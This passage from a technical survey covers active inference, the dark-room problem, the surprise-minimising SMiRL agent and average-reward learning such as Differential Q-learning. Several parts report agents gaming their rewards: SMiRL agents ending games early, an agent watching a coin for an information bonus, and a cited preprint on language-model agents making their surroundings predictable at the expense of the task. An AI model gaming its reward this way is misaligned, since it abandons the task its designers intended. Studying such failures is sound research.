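If reward is log C, the first term is reward with its sign reversed. The second term favours plans that could lead to many different states. Suppose C gives state A a probability of 0.7 and state B 0.3. One lever always leads to A. The other leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B otherwise. The first lever has an expected surprise of 0.51 bits and the second 0.88, so a reward maximiser pulls the first. But the second lever also has an entropy of 0.88 bits, which reduces its expected free energy to 0, so an active inference agent pulls the second.

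Da Costa and colleagues show when the two kinds of agent agree. They multiply the rewards by a number β, which sharpens the preferences, and let β grow without limit, so that the reward term outweighs the entropy term. With the levers, this happens once β exceeds about 2.4. For the two to agree, the agent must also know the transition probabilities and infer states exactly.

Under these conditions, the standard scheme is sure to choose reward-optimal actions only if it plans one step ahead. With longer horizons it can fail, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose one door leads to a room with either a red or a blue light, each with probability 1/2. Pressing the button that matches the light earns 1, and pressing the other earns nothing. A second door leads to a sure 0.6. An agent that can see the light before pressing should take the first door and earn 1. But "first door, then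 red button" and "first door, then blue button" each earn only 0.5 on average, so the standard scheme takes the second door. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also identifies this limitation, noting that a score for a fixed sequence does not represent how later actions depend on what the agent observes.

A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in every state it might reach. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the scheme is reward-optimal for any finite horizon under the same conditions, and that it breaks ties in favour of the plan with the most varied future states. When some states are hidden, it also favours informative observations. Da Costa and colleagues caution that practical versions usually infer states only approximately, so performance depends on how good the approximation is.

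These theorems cover only finite horizons, so they do not show that either scheme maximises a long-run average. In the two-valley example, even a perfect planner stays where it is if its horizon is shorter than 40 steps.

### A bonus for information

When states are hidden, expected free energy is often written as a reward with a bonus. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the reward for one step as

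expected log-probability of the next observation under the preferences + expected information gain.

Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs when the observation arrives. Wei compares this agent with a Bayes-optimal one, which maximises expected reward and accounts for everything it may learn when it plans. The Bayes-optimal agent needs no bonus for information gain, because it already gathers information when doing so will lead to enough reward later, like the person who looks at the light before pressing a button.

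The standard active inference agent plans as if it would make no more observations, and Wei's result is that the bonus partly makes up for this. For an agent that plans in this way without a bonus, the loss in discounted reward compared with the Bayes-optimal agent is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + KγR × I/(1 − γ)².

Here, I is the average information gain of the Bayes-optimal agent and R is the largest possible reward. ε measures errors in choosing actions, and K depends on how differently the agents behave. Adding the bonus lowers this limit by K × I/(1 − γ).

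With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 9,900 × K × I and the reduction is 100 × K × I, about 1%. With γ = 0.999, the reduction is about 0.1%. Both formulas give upper limits on the loss, and a smaller upper limit does not prove that the loss itself is smaller. Wei notes that the limits are conservative and that the bonus could help more than they imply.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. An observation must, on average, raise expected reward by at least as much as it lowers the information left to gain. The agent with the bonus must, by a particular measure, choose actions at least as well as the agent without it. Both agents must expect to gain at least 2.9 bits of information at every step. Wei points out that in many problems the value of information soon falls to zero, and the agents then behave almost alike.

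The result also does not carry over to a long-run average, because the second term of the limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, even when multiplied by 1 − γ.

Wei also warns that the bonus can distract an agent from its task. Over an endless run, the bonus affects the average only if the agent can keep gaining new information. Suppose an agent can do its job, at an average log-preference of −1 bit per step, or watch a machine that tosses a hidden coin at every step and then reveals it. Watching has a log-preference of −1.5 bits but yields 1 bit of information per step. With the bonus, the job scores −1 and the coin −0.5, so the agent watches the coin forever. Wei's remedy is to multiply the log-preferences by a constant, which reduces the relative weight of information. In this example, the agent does its job if the constant is above 2.

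### Disputes about expected free energy

Researchers disagree about why an agent should minimise expected free energy. Champion and colleagues find no single definition of it in the literature, and try to derive four common formulas from one starting point. They can derive all four from the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, plus a penalty for states that produce uncertain observations. However, nobody has rigorously justified that starting point. The version that compares predicted and preferred states instead has a justification, but leads to only two of the four formulas.

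Recovering all four formulas also requires the preferred distribution to link states to observations in the same way as the agent's model does. In the pump example, a worn pump must vibrate with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, even under the preferred distribution. The preferred frequency of vibration must therefore lie between 10% and 90%, so an operator cannot specify a preference for a pump that never vibrates.

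Kenny goes further and does without expected free energy. He treats future observations as additional unknowns and infers them by minimising a single divergence, which covers both perception and action. His criterion differs only by an entropy term from one version of expected free energy, though that version was not in use. The dispute is therefore partly about derivation, because Kenny arrives at a similar formula without the approximations that others needed.

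Two papers from 2026 address how agents compute a plan. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on special-purpose tree search or dynamic programming. If all thought and behaviour come from minimising variational free energy, as the free energy principle claims, planning should use the same kind of inference as perception. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, traces a difficulty to averaging over future outcomes, which destroys the mathematical form that message passing, a standard inference method, relies on. Kouw replaces the information bonus with a constraint that the agent's plans yield at least a certain amount of information. For one setting of the constraint's multiplier, the solution is the same as with expected free energy.

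Sennesh and colleagues' objective contains no expected free energy, so these criticisms do not apply to it directly. Its weakness is that it weights the two surprises equally, and that weighting determined whether the operator repaired the pump.

### The dark room

The dark-room objection is that if organisms minimise surprise, it is hard to see why they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing happens in such a room and every sensation is predictable. The operator who lets the pump wear out because a worn pump is predictable is a similar case.

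Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on an agent's model. Evolution and experience have given people models that lead them to expect to eat, move about and see daylight. A life in the dark would therefore be highly surprising to them, and growing hunger would make it more so. A dark room suits only an animal that expects one, such as a cave-dweller.

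One objection to this reply is that it puts the goal into the prior, the set of expectations the agent starts with. On this account, people leave the room because their model assigns a high probability to food and light, but that probability then has the same effect on behaviour as a reward for food and light. As the pump example showed, one can turn any list of rewards into a reference model. So the claim that an agent minimises surprise rules out no behaviour unless somebody specifies the model independently, for example from measurements of the body temperatures at which an animal survives.

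The rejoinder is convincing about the goal. Champion and colleagues also insist on keeping an agent's preferences separate from its predictions, and note that some earlier papers equated the two. But active inference still differs from reward maximisation, because the entropy and information terms affect what the agent does, as in the examples of the two levers and the hidden coin.

A separate reference model does not exclude the dark room either. Suppose the dark room produces 5 bits of reference surprise per step and no sensory surprise, while ordinary life produces 2 bits of each. Ordinary life then has the lower total, at 4 bits rather than 5. If ordinary life were less predictable and produced 4 bits of sensory surprise, its total would rise to 6 bits and the dark room would have the lower total.

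The reply also works only if the agent's expectations stay fixed. Suppose the agent updates its reference model from what it experiences. It starts by giving darkness a probability of 1/32, as if it had seen 32 moments of which one was dark, and adds each new moment to the count. Its surprise at the dark falls from 5 bits to 1 bit after 30 steps and approaches 0. A long-run average makes this worse, because the surprise of the first steps in the dark does not affect the average. The behaviour of an agent such as SMiRL, which learns from its own experience what to expect, therefore depends heavily on whether its surroundings include a dark room.

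## SMiRL: an agent trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), built an agent that learns from its own experience what to expect, and rewarded it only for avoiding surprise. Berseth and colleagues argue that realistic surroundings are rarely as quiet as a dark room, where such an agent could settle. Enemies attack, blocks pile up and objects knock a robot over, so an agent can keep its surroundings familiar only by acting skilfully.

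### A reward for familiar states

The agent starts each episode, or attempt at a task, with no estimate of which states are likely. After every step, it fits a probability distribution p to all the states it has visited in that episode. The reward for the next state s is log p(s), the negative of the surprise.

For Tetris, the model records how often a block has filled each square of the board and treats the squares as independent. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty gives 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full gives 3.32 bits. A tower that rises into rarely filled squares therefore increases surprise, and clearing rows helps keep those squares empty. For the robot tasks, the model is a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each feature of the state.

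The SMiRL agent uses its record of the past both to predict states and to define which states are good, whereas the agent of Sennesh and colleagues has a separate reference model. A designer can still influence the SMiRL agent's goal by adding desired states to the record before the episode starts. Berseth and colleagues did this with Tetris boards showing a box or a checkerboard, and the agent built similar patterns.

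### Why the policy has to see the model

Because the surprise reward also depends on which states the agent has visited before, the problem is no longer an MDP. If an agent has spent nine of its ten steps so far in the kitchen, another step there has a surprise of 0.15 bits, but if it has spent only one there, the same step has a surprise of 3.32 bits. A policy whose only input is the current room cannot distinguish these cases.

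Berseth and colleagues therefore add the model's parameters and the number of steps so far to the state. The number of steps determines how much a new observation changes the model. If the kitchen's share is 0.9, one step elsewhere lowers it to 0.82 when the agent has taken 10 steps, but only to 0.899 when it has taken 1,000. With this extra information the problem is an MDP again, and ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms apply. The agent can also take into account how its actions will change its expectations, so it may enter an unfamiliar place because staying there will make the place familiar.

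One version of SMiRL does not meet this condition. It uses a neural network to compress images before measuring surprise, and the network keeps learning between episodes. The policy's input doesn't include the network's parameters, so the reward for the same input changes as the network learns. Berseth and colleagues found that this did not hurt the results.

### A sum over an episode

SMiRL maximises the sum of these rewards over an episode, not their long-run average, so early surprise counts in full. In the Tetris, Doom and HauntedHouse tasks, a training episode lasts 500 steps, and the record of states resets for each episode. Berseth and colleagues name surprise minimisation without episodes as future work, and say that estimating surprise over long sequences is still difficult.

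Early experience also has a lasting effect, because it stays in the record. Suppose an agent searches for 50 steps and then stays in one room, and its model gives the room a probability equal to its share of past steps. After 50 steps in the room, the next step still adds 1 bit of surprise, and after 450 steps it adds 0.15 bits. Leaving out the first step in the room, which the model gave zero probability, the total surprise is about 230 bits over the next 450 steps and about 780 bits over the next million. The total grows without limit, but slowly enough that the average per step goes to 0. In an endless version of SMiRL, the search would therefore have no effect on the long-run average, even though it never stops adding to the total.

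In such an endless version, the average surprise would approach the entropy of the shares of time the agent spends in each state, so the pump operator would again leave a worn pump unrepaired.

Summing rewards over an episode can also favour ending it early. In Tetris, each step's reward is zero or negative, so 10 steps at 5 bits of surprise score better than 500 steps at 1 bit. Berseth and colleagues found that their agents tried to finish early. In Doom, the agents ended the game quickly, returning to a familiar starting state, and in Tetris they stacked pieces in a single tower. The researchers made the Doom player invulnerable during training, and had the Tetris board reset after a loss while the episode and its record continued. The agents received no reward for the task itself, but these design choices helped make survival the best way to avoid surprise.

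### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

The main experiments compare SMiRL with ICM and RND, two methods that reward an agent for reaching novel or unpredictable states, and with an "oracle" trained on the task's true reward. The Tetris board has 4 columns and 10 rows, and each piece covers three squares. The results are averages over 6 training runs with different random seeds. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played without dying, on a par with an oracle trained to avoid deaths. One likely reason is that SMiRL's reward gives feedback at every step, while the oracle's reward changes only when the agent loses. Agents trained with ICM and RND created increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse over time.

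In two scenarios from VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. SMiRL learned to dodge them, again over 6 seeds, while the novelty-seeking agents got worse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes another flaw in rewarding surprise. An agent that can keep a random display running goes on earning reward from it without learning anything. The agent still prefers this as the discount factor approaches 1, so looking further ahead does not fix the flaw.

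The robot tasks use a simulated humanoid, with 12 random seeds. The humanoid starts at the edge of a cliff moving forward at 1 metre per second, stands on a platform that moves backwards at the same speed, or stands on a pedestal while boxes hit it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks, while the novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. On the moving platform, SMiRL learned to jump forward but did not find a good walking gait until Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty.

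Ending an episode when the robot falls can influence what the agent learns, so Berseth and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with episodes of fixed length. SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, but training was difficult on the moving platform.

### The haunted house

HauntedHouse is the most direct test of whether an agent will accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. The agent starts on the left of a map and sees only part of it. Enemies chase the agent, but they cannot enter a safe room on the right. The doors on the way there move between episodes, so the agent has to search for them, which exposes it to unfamiliar views. Berseth and colleagues found that surprise is higher early in an episode, while the agent looks for the doors, and much lower later.

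Although the safe room was better by SMiRL's own measure, the agent did not find this policy with the surprise reward alone, because it explored too little to reach the room. It succeeded once Berseth and colleagues added a bonus based on how often it had visited each location. Similarly, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that agents rewarded for relieving simulated needs mostly failed a task that would have earned them more reward.

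The bonus also makes the result harder to interpret, because it may have caused some of the searching. One test would be to remove the bonus after the agent has found the safe room, continue training, and see whether the agent still looks for the doors. Berseth and colleagues report neither such a test nor the number of seeds for this task. They also did not vary the length of the search or the episode to find out how much early surprise the agent would accept.

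An agent that minimises its long-run average surprise would accept any finite amount of extra surprise to reach a place where surprise stays lower, but an agent that minimises total surprise over an episode would not. In the earlier example of the two valleys, crossing the pass adds 3 bits of surprise per step and saves 1 bit per step afterwards. Over 500 steps, crossing lowers the total only if it takes fewer than 125 steps. Both kinds of agent would make a short crossing, so behaviour on a single task with a worthwhile search, such as HauntedHouse, doesn't show which objective an agent has.

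### When avoiding surprise takes skill

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if it keeps producing new states even when the agent does nothing purposeful. They measure this by comparing the entropy of the states visited by three agents, one trained with SMiRL, one trained with RND and one that acts at random. In a stable environment, the random agent's entropy should be almost as low as SMiRL's, and RND's should be much higher. In an unstable one, the random agent's should be close to RND's, and only SMiRL's should be much lower. The relative entropy gap adds the two differences:

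gap = (RND − random) + (SMiRL − random).

A negative gap indicates an unstable environment. The values below come from the entropies Berseth and colleagues list for each agent, averaged over 3 seeds. TakeCover and DefendTheLine are the two Doom scenarios, and the last six rows are Atari games.

| Environment | RND − random | SMiRL − random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
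| TakeCover | 1.2 | −7.3 | −6.1 |
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.3 | −43.6 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −4.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

For TakeCover, the paper's own summary gives a gap of −8.5, apparently because RND's difference has the wrong sign there.

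The pattern supports the claim that Tetris and the Doom scenarios suit SMiRL better than most of these Atari games. But the gap can be positive even when avoiding surprise isn't trivial. In Gravitar, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 26.5, and the gap is positive only because RND raised it by more. In River Raid, SMiRL ended with a higher entropy than the random agent, so it failed at its objective. Measuring the gap also requires training both agents, so a designer can't use it to decide in advance whether SMiRL is worth training.

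### Making the agent leave the dark room

Researchers later tried to make surprise minimisation useful in quiet environments too. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) let two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy is rewarded for reaching familiar observations, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward, so it learns to leave the agent in situations from which familiar observations are hard to reach.

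Fickinger and colleagues found it helpful to count surprise only in the second half of Control's turn. If a turn lasts 20 steps, surprise in the first 10 isn't counted, so Control can go through an unfamiliar stretch to reach a more predictable place. This is a finite counterpart of prefix independence, with a fixed limit on how long the uncounted period can last.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall, while RND got stuck on the lights. Together, the two competing policies visited all four rooms during training. Control first learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to return to the lights, and Control then learned to lock the door between the dark room and the lights. They also prove that the competition makes the agent come within T steps of every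 state. The proof assumes that a room with minimal randomness lies exactly T steps from everywhere, which is true of few real environments.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes a single agent that either minimises or maximises surprise throughout an episode. An algorithm chooses between the two by comparing the agent's entropy at the end of each episode with that of a random agent. Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If minimising surprise lowers entropy to 4 and maximising it raises entropy to 12, the changes are 60% and 20%, so the algorithm comes to favour minimising.

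In a static maze, the surprise-minimising agent stood still, while the adaptive agent found the exit. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves. In a small field, a random agent already catches most of the butterflies, so the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. An agent can therefore have a large effect on entropy without doing anything useful. All these results are averages over 5 seeds, with a discount factor of 0.99.

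The two papers also report conflicting results on the Atari game Freeway, in which the player has to cross a busy road. SMiRL did best of all the methods Fickinger and colleagues tested, while the surprise-minimising agent of Hugessen and colleagues scored zero. The two groups used different learning algorithms, so SMiRL's results on a particular game may depend on the implementation as well as the objective.

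*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) seeks a single reward that works in both the maze and the butterfly field without anyone choosing a direction. It still uses discounting and episodes of 100 steps. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes language-model agents that earned an extra reward for correctly predicting their next observation. At every fixed weight tested for this reward, training led the agents to make their surroundings predictable at the expense of the task. They avoided this only when the extra reward stopped early in training, while it was still helping.

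### A true average of unpredictability

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, also express predictability as a long-run average. They minimise the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state when the present state is known. A robot that almost always alternates between two rooms has an entropy rate near 0, because an observer can predict its next move. SMiRL's model ignores the order of the visits, so it gives each room a probability of about 1/2 and counts about 1 bit of surprise at every step.

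The uncertainty about the next state depends on how the policy randomises, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the state and action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. This is never larger than the full uncertainty, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy. Some deterministic policy minimises the long-run average of this remaining uncertainty, and it therefore also minimises the entropy rate. The proof assumes that under every policy the agent can keep returning to every state, so it does not cover environments where the agent can get trapped.

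In a simulated highway task, Jarne Ornia and colleagues combined this objective with a reward for driving fast and a penalty for collisions. With the highest weight on predictability, the agent drove about 10% more slowly than an ordinary one and stopped overtaking. Its average episode length rose from 24.4 to 29.6 steps and its total reward from 18.9 to 20.9, but its reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. At a roundabout, where most of the unpredictability came from the roundabout itself, the agent kept a constant high speed to get through quickly.

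## Differential Q-learning: learning an average from one unbroken run

SMiRL's agents learned in episodes, starting afresh after each one. An agent that maximises a long-run average may get only one run, in which case it must learn while it acts. If it knew all the rewards and transition probabilities, it could solve the average-reward optimality equation for the best average and the bias of each state. Otherwise, it has to estimate the best average and the biases from experience.

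In Schwartz's R-learning (1993), the agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the bias of taking a now and acting well afterwards. It also keeps a single number, R̄, as its estimate of the best average. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

r − R̄ + highest value in s′.

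It then moves R̄ towards r plus the rise in value from s to s′, but only if a had the highest value in s. Exploratory actions tend to be worse, so including them would pull the estimate down. Xu and colleagues object that this rule wastes experience, especially early on, when the agent has to explore. Schwartz also gave no proof that the estimates converge.

A later algorithm, RVI Q-learning, came with a proof of convergence. In place of R̄, it subtracts a number computed from the table, such as the value of one fixed action in one fixed state. The designer has to choose this reference.

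### One error, two updates

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced an algorithm that needs neither a reference nor a special rule for exploratory actions. After each step, Differential Q-learning computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r − R̄ + (maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)

and uses it in both updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

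R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ.

The rest of the table stays the same. The error is positive if the step went better than the current estimates implied. The step size α sets how far each error moves the value of the action just taken. A large α makes learning fast but also makes the values fluctuate more with chance rewards. The positive constant η sets how fast R̄ moves compared with the values.

Setting R̄ to the average of the rewards received so far would be simpler, but that average reflects how the agent has been acting, including its exploration. Wan, Naik and Sutton showed this on the two-choice MDP with a related algorithm, Differential TD-learning, which evaluates a fixed policy. The policy they evaluated goes left or right with equal probability and has an average reward of 0.3. The data came from an agent that went left nine times in ten, so the average observed reward would be 0.22. The algorithm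 weighted each error by the evaluated policy's probability of the action divided by the agent's, which is 0.5/0.9 for left and 0.5/0.1 for right, and its estimate converged to 0.3. Differential Q-learning doesn't need these weights because the maximum in δ already refers to the best next action.

In their main experiment, an agent with 10 servers decides whether to accept the customer at the head of a queue. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. In 30 runs of 80,000 steps, Differential Q-learning learned at about the same speed for a wide range of α and η. RVI Q-learning did as well when its reference was a state–action pair that occurs often under the best policy, but much worse with some of the 88 possible pairs. A designer can hardly know in advance which pairs will occur often. Xu and colleagues found that the results of a neural-network version of RVI Q-learning also varied widely with the choice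 of reference state, on a task with eight sensors.

### A courier with three states

Suppose a courier at the depot (state A) can do odd jobs for a reward of 1 per step or leave on a delivery. The delivery takes three steps, from A to B, B to C, and C back to A, with rewards of 0, 0 and 6. Deliveries therefore average 2 per step, compared with 1 for odd jobs.

All values and R̄ start at 0. Because α = η = 1/2, each update changes a value by half the error and R̄ by a quarter of the error. The courier tries odd jobs once and a delivery once, then always takes the action with the higher value.

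| Step | State and action | Reward | δ | New value of the action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, odd job | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A, leave | 0 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| 3 | B, continue | 0 | −0.19 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| 4 | C, return | 6 | 6.36 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| 5 | A, odd job | 1 | −0.73 | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| 6 | A, odd job | 1 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 1.41 |
| 7 | A, leave | 0 | −1.38 | −0.81 | 1.07 |

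At step 4, for example, δ = 6 − 0.14 + 0.50 − 0 = 6.36. The reward of 6 raises R̄ to 1.73, so an odd job that pays 1 is now below average. Each further odd job lowers the value of doing odd jobs, and after two of them the courier leaves again. The value of leaving falls at step 7 because the table does not yet show that B leads to a large reward. The courier does two more odd jobs at steps 10 and 11, and from step 12 always leaves on a delivery. After 20 steps R̄ is 1.99.

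### Values without a zero point

In the solution for the courier, being at B is worth 2 more than being at A, and being at C is worth 4 more than being at A. The optimality equation fixes only these differences, so the values 0, 2 and 4 satisfy it, and so do 10, 12 and 14. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that this ambiguity seldom matters, since usually only the ranking of policies counts. They also extend differential methods to learn the long-run distribution of rewards as well as the average.

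The constant that Differential Q-learning arrives at depends on η and the starting values. Each update changes R̄ by η times the change in the sum of the table, so if everything starts at 0, R̄ always equals η times that sum. With R̄ = 2 and η = 1/2, the four values must add up to 4, which makes leaving A worth −0.25, provided the courier keeps trying odd jobs now and then. With η = 1, leaving A would be worth −0.75, and the courier would act the same way. Wan, Naik and Sutton's proof uses this relation to rewrite the algorithm as a form of RVI Q-learning. To recover the true biases, which average zero over the run, they add a second estimator that treats the values as rewards, learns their average and subtracts it.

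The missing zero point also makes the average case harder to analyse. The Bellman operator takes a table of values and returns the right-hand side of the optimality equation. With discounting, if two tables differ by at most D in any entry, the operator's results differ by at most γD. This makes it a contraction, so applying it repeatedly brings any two tables together at a single solution. Without discounting, adding 10 to every value adds 10 to every result, so the two tables stay 10 apart. The equation for evaluating a policy then has infinitely many solutions. A contraction can have only one, so, as Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, the operator for evaluating a policy is not a contraction under any measure of distance.

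Another difficulty is that average reward has no effective horizon. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) explains that cutting off an average-reward calculation early introduces an error that depends on the policy's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the run. Letting γ approach 1 in known results for discounting does not help, because some of those bounds grow with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) and so become infinite even when multiplied by 1 − γ.

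Arda and Eryilmaz therefore analyse the average directly, for a method that shifts a policy step by step towards better actions. Their bound on the data needed grows with St³ + SAt², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and t the mixing time. The best earlier bound grew with SAt³. With 100 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 50, the new expression is about an eighth of the old one. This result requires a simulator that can start from any state. Their version for values computed from a linear formula needs only one unbroken run. Both results assume that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy.

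### When the estimates converge

Wan, Naik and Sutton prove that, with probability 1, R̄ converges to the best average, the table converges to a solution of the optimality equation, and the policy that always takes the highest-valued action comes to have the best average. They assume that

- the MDP is communicating;
- the solution is unique up to a constant;
- each state–action pair has its own step size, which shrinks at a suitable rate;
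- the agent updates every pair infinitely often;
- the most-updated pair gets at most a fixed multiple of the updates of the least-updated one.

The first condition excludes traps. The second can fail even in an MDP with two states. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for staying in either of two rooms and 0 for moving to the other. The equation then holds whenever the rooms' values differ by at most 1.

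The last condition requires the agent to keep exploring, so it continually loses some reward. In the queuing task, both algorithms chose at random on 10% of steps and typically levelled off at a reward of about 2.6 per step, while the best possible was close to 2.7. The guarantee applies to the learned policy, and the agent's average reward during the run can be lower than that policy's.

Later papers relaxed some of these conditions. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves convergence for a family of RVI Q-learning algorithms when the MDP is only weakly communicating. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers a generalised version in which actions can take varying lengths of time.

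Research in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on the third condition. A local clock shrinks the step size with the number of visits to a state or state-action pair, while a global clock shrinks it with the total number of steps. If the agent first reaches a state at step 100, a local clock gives that visit the initial step size, and a global clock gives it the hundredth step size in the sequence. Discounted learning converges with either clock.

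Chen and Nanda (2025) show in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* that average-reward Q-learning needs local clocks to converge to the correct target. With local clocks and a step that centres the values, the expected squared error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many steps.

The result is less strict for an agent that only evaluates a fixed policy. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that Differential TD-learning can converge without a local clock. But *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) shows that convergence is then no longer guaranteed for every positive η. With a global clock, frequently visited states have more influence on the shared estimate R̄, and η determines how strongly R̄ affects all the values.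 Engineers who use a single step size for convenience therefore need to take more care when learning an average than when learning a discounted sum.

Tian and colleagues change the algorithm instead. They require the values to average zero over the run, which leaves a single solution. To estimate this correction without bias, they sample from two independent runs of the same policy. The data needed then grows with the square of a number that measures how hard the problem is, as it does in discounted learning. Most earlier bounds grew with the fourth power of that number. An agent in the real world usually has only one run, so they also give a version for that case. Their method evaluates a policy but does not search for a better one.

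### Robots that may fall

Algorithms that use a table are impractical for large problems, which need neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested five standard deep-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN) on 15 simulated-robot tasks and six Atari games with no time limit. The algorithms maximise discounted reward, but the study scored them by average reward per step, over ten runs each. The percentages below compare scores after subtracting a random policy's score.

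Having only one unbroken run made learning much harder. On three of the five tasks without resets, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Occasional random resets raised SAC's score by 1,384% for a swimming robot and by 201% for a humanoid that had to stand up. The humanoid had been getting stuck in poor positions. The swimmer's angle had drifted to −50 radians, so the network kept receiving values that were new to it. Converting the angle to the range from −π to π, without any resets, raised SAC's score by 1,027%. Neither problem comes from discounting, so switching to a long-run average objective would probably not have solved them.

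Robots that were reset after each fall learned to behave differently when rewards after the fall counted. A humanoid trained with SAC on the endless task earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, despite a penalty of 10 per fall. When trained only on the reward up to the first fall, it earned 6.16 per step and fell 1.4 times. The first robot fell more often because running recklessly earned more, even with the penalties. In another test, however, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut its falls from 215 to 2 and hardly changed its reward before penalties. Most of the falls had therefore been unnecessary, and the learner had not found the best policy.

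Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the four algorithms' scores on the walking humanoid by 42% to 75%, even though it should bring a discounted agent closer to the best average. Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies in an endless task, hurt performance even more, and three of the four algorithms then did worse than a random policy.

*Reward Centering* (2024), by Naik and others, introduced a method that addresses both problems by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward while keeping γ. Without centering, the discounted values of A, B and C for the courier who always delivers are about 198, 200 and 202 with γ = 0.99, and about 1,998, 2,000 and 2,002 with γ = 0.999. A network must learn the small differences on top of a large common part, which equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Centering removes most of this common part.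 The update is the same as in Differential Q-learning, except that the next state's value is multiplied by γ.

| Algorithm | Average gain from centering, 15 robot tasks |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% |
| TD3 | 22% |
| SAC | 158% |
| PPO | 9% |

SAC's average gain is misleading because the swimmer task alone gained 2,273%, while the mean gain on the other 14 tasks was about 7%. On a reaching task, centering changed every algorithm's score by less than 1%, so ordinary discounted learners did about as well there. DQN gained about 11% on the Atari games.

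Naik and others had found on small problems that γ affects only how fast the agent learns when rewards are centered, even if γ is close to 1. In the larger tasks of Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, a very high γ still lowered final performance, though much less than without centering. A moderate discount factor can therefore still work better in practice, even when the goal is a high long-run average.

This study did not include agents that maximise the average without discounting. It cites four papers, from 2021 to 2024, that built undiscounted versions of popular algorithms and reported better results than the discounted versions on simulated robots. Those papers were meant mainly to show that a new algorithm worked, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

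### Two firms that could undercut each other

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives an example of average-maximising agents that pass up an immediate gain. Two simulated firms set prices simultaneously in each period, and each sees only its own profit and both firms' last prices. Undercutting a high-priced rival raises a firm's profit for one period, but the rival may respond. The firms learn with an average-reward version of SAC. Frick chose the average partly because a discount factor makes little sense for short periods, since 0.99 per half-hour compounds to about 10⁻⁷⁷ per year.

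After 50,000 periods, average profits in 100 simulations were about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Frick then switched off learning and exploration. The firms settled at steady prices, so they gave up the one-period gain. To test whether giving it up was worthwhile, Frick forced one firm to set its most profitable price for a single period and tracked profits for 100 periods.

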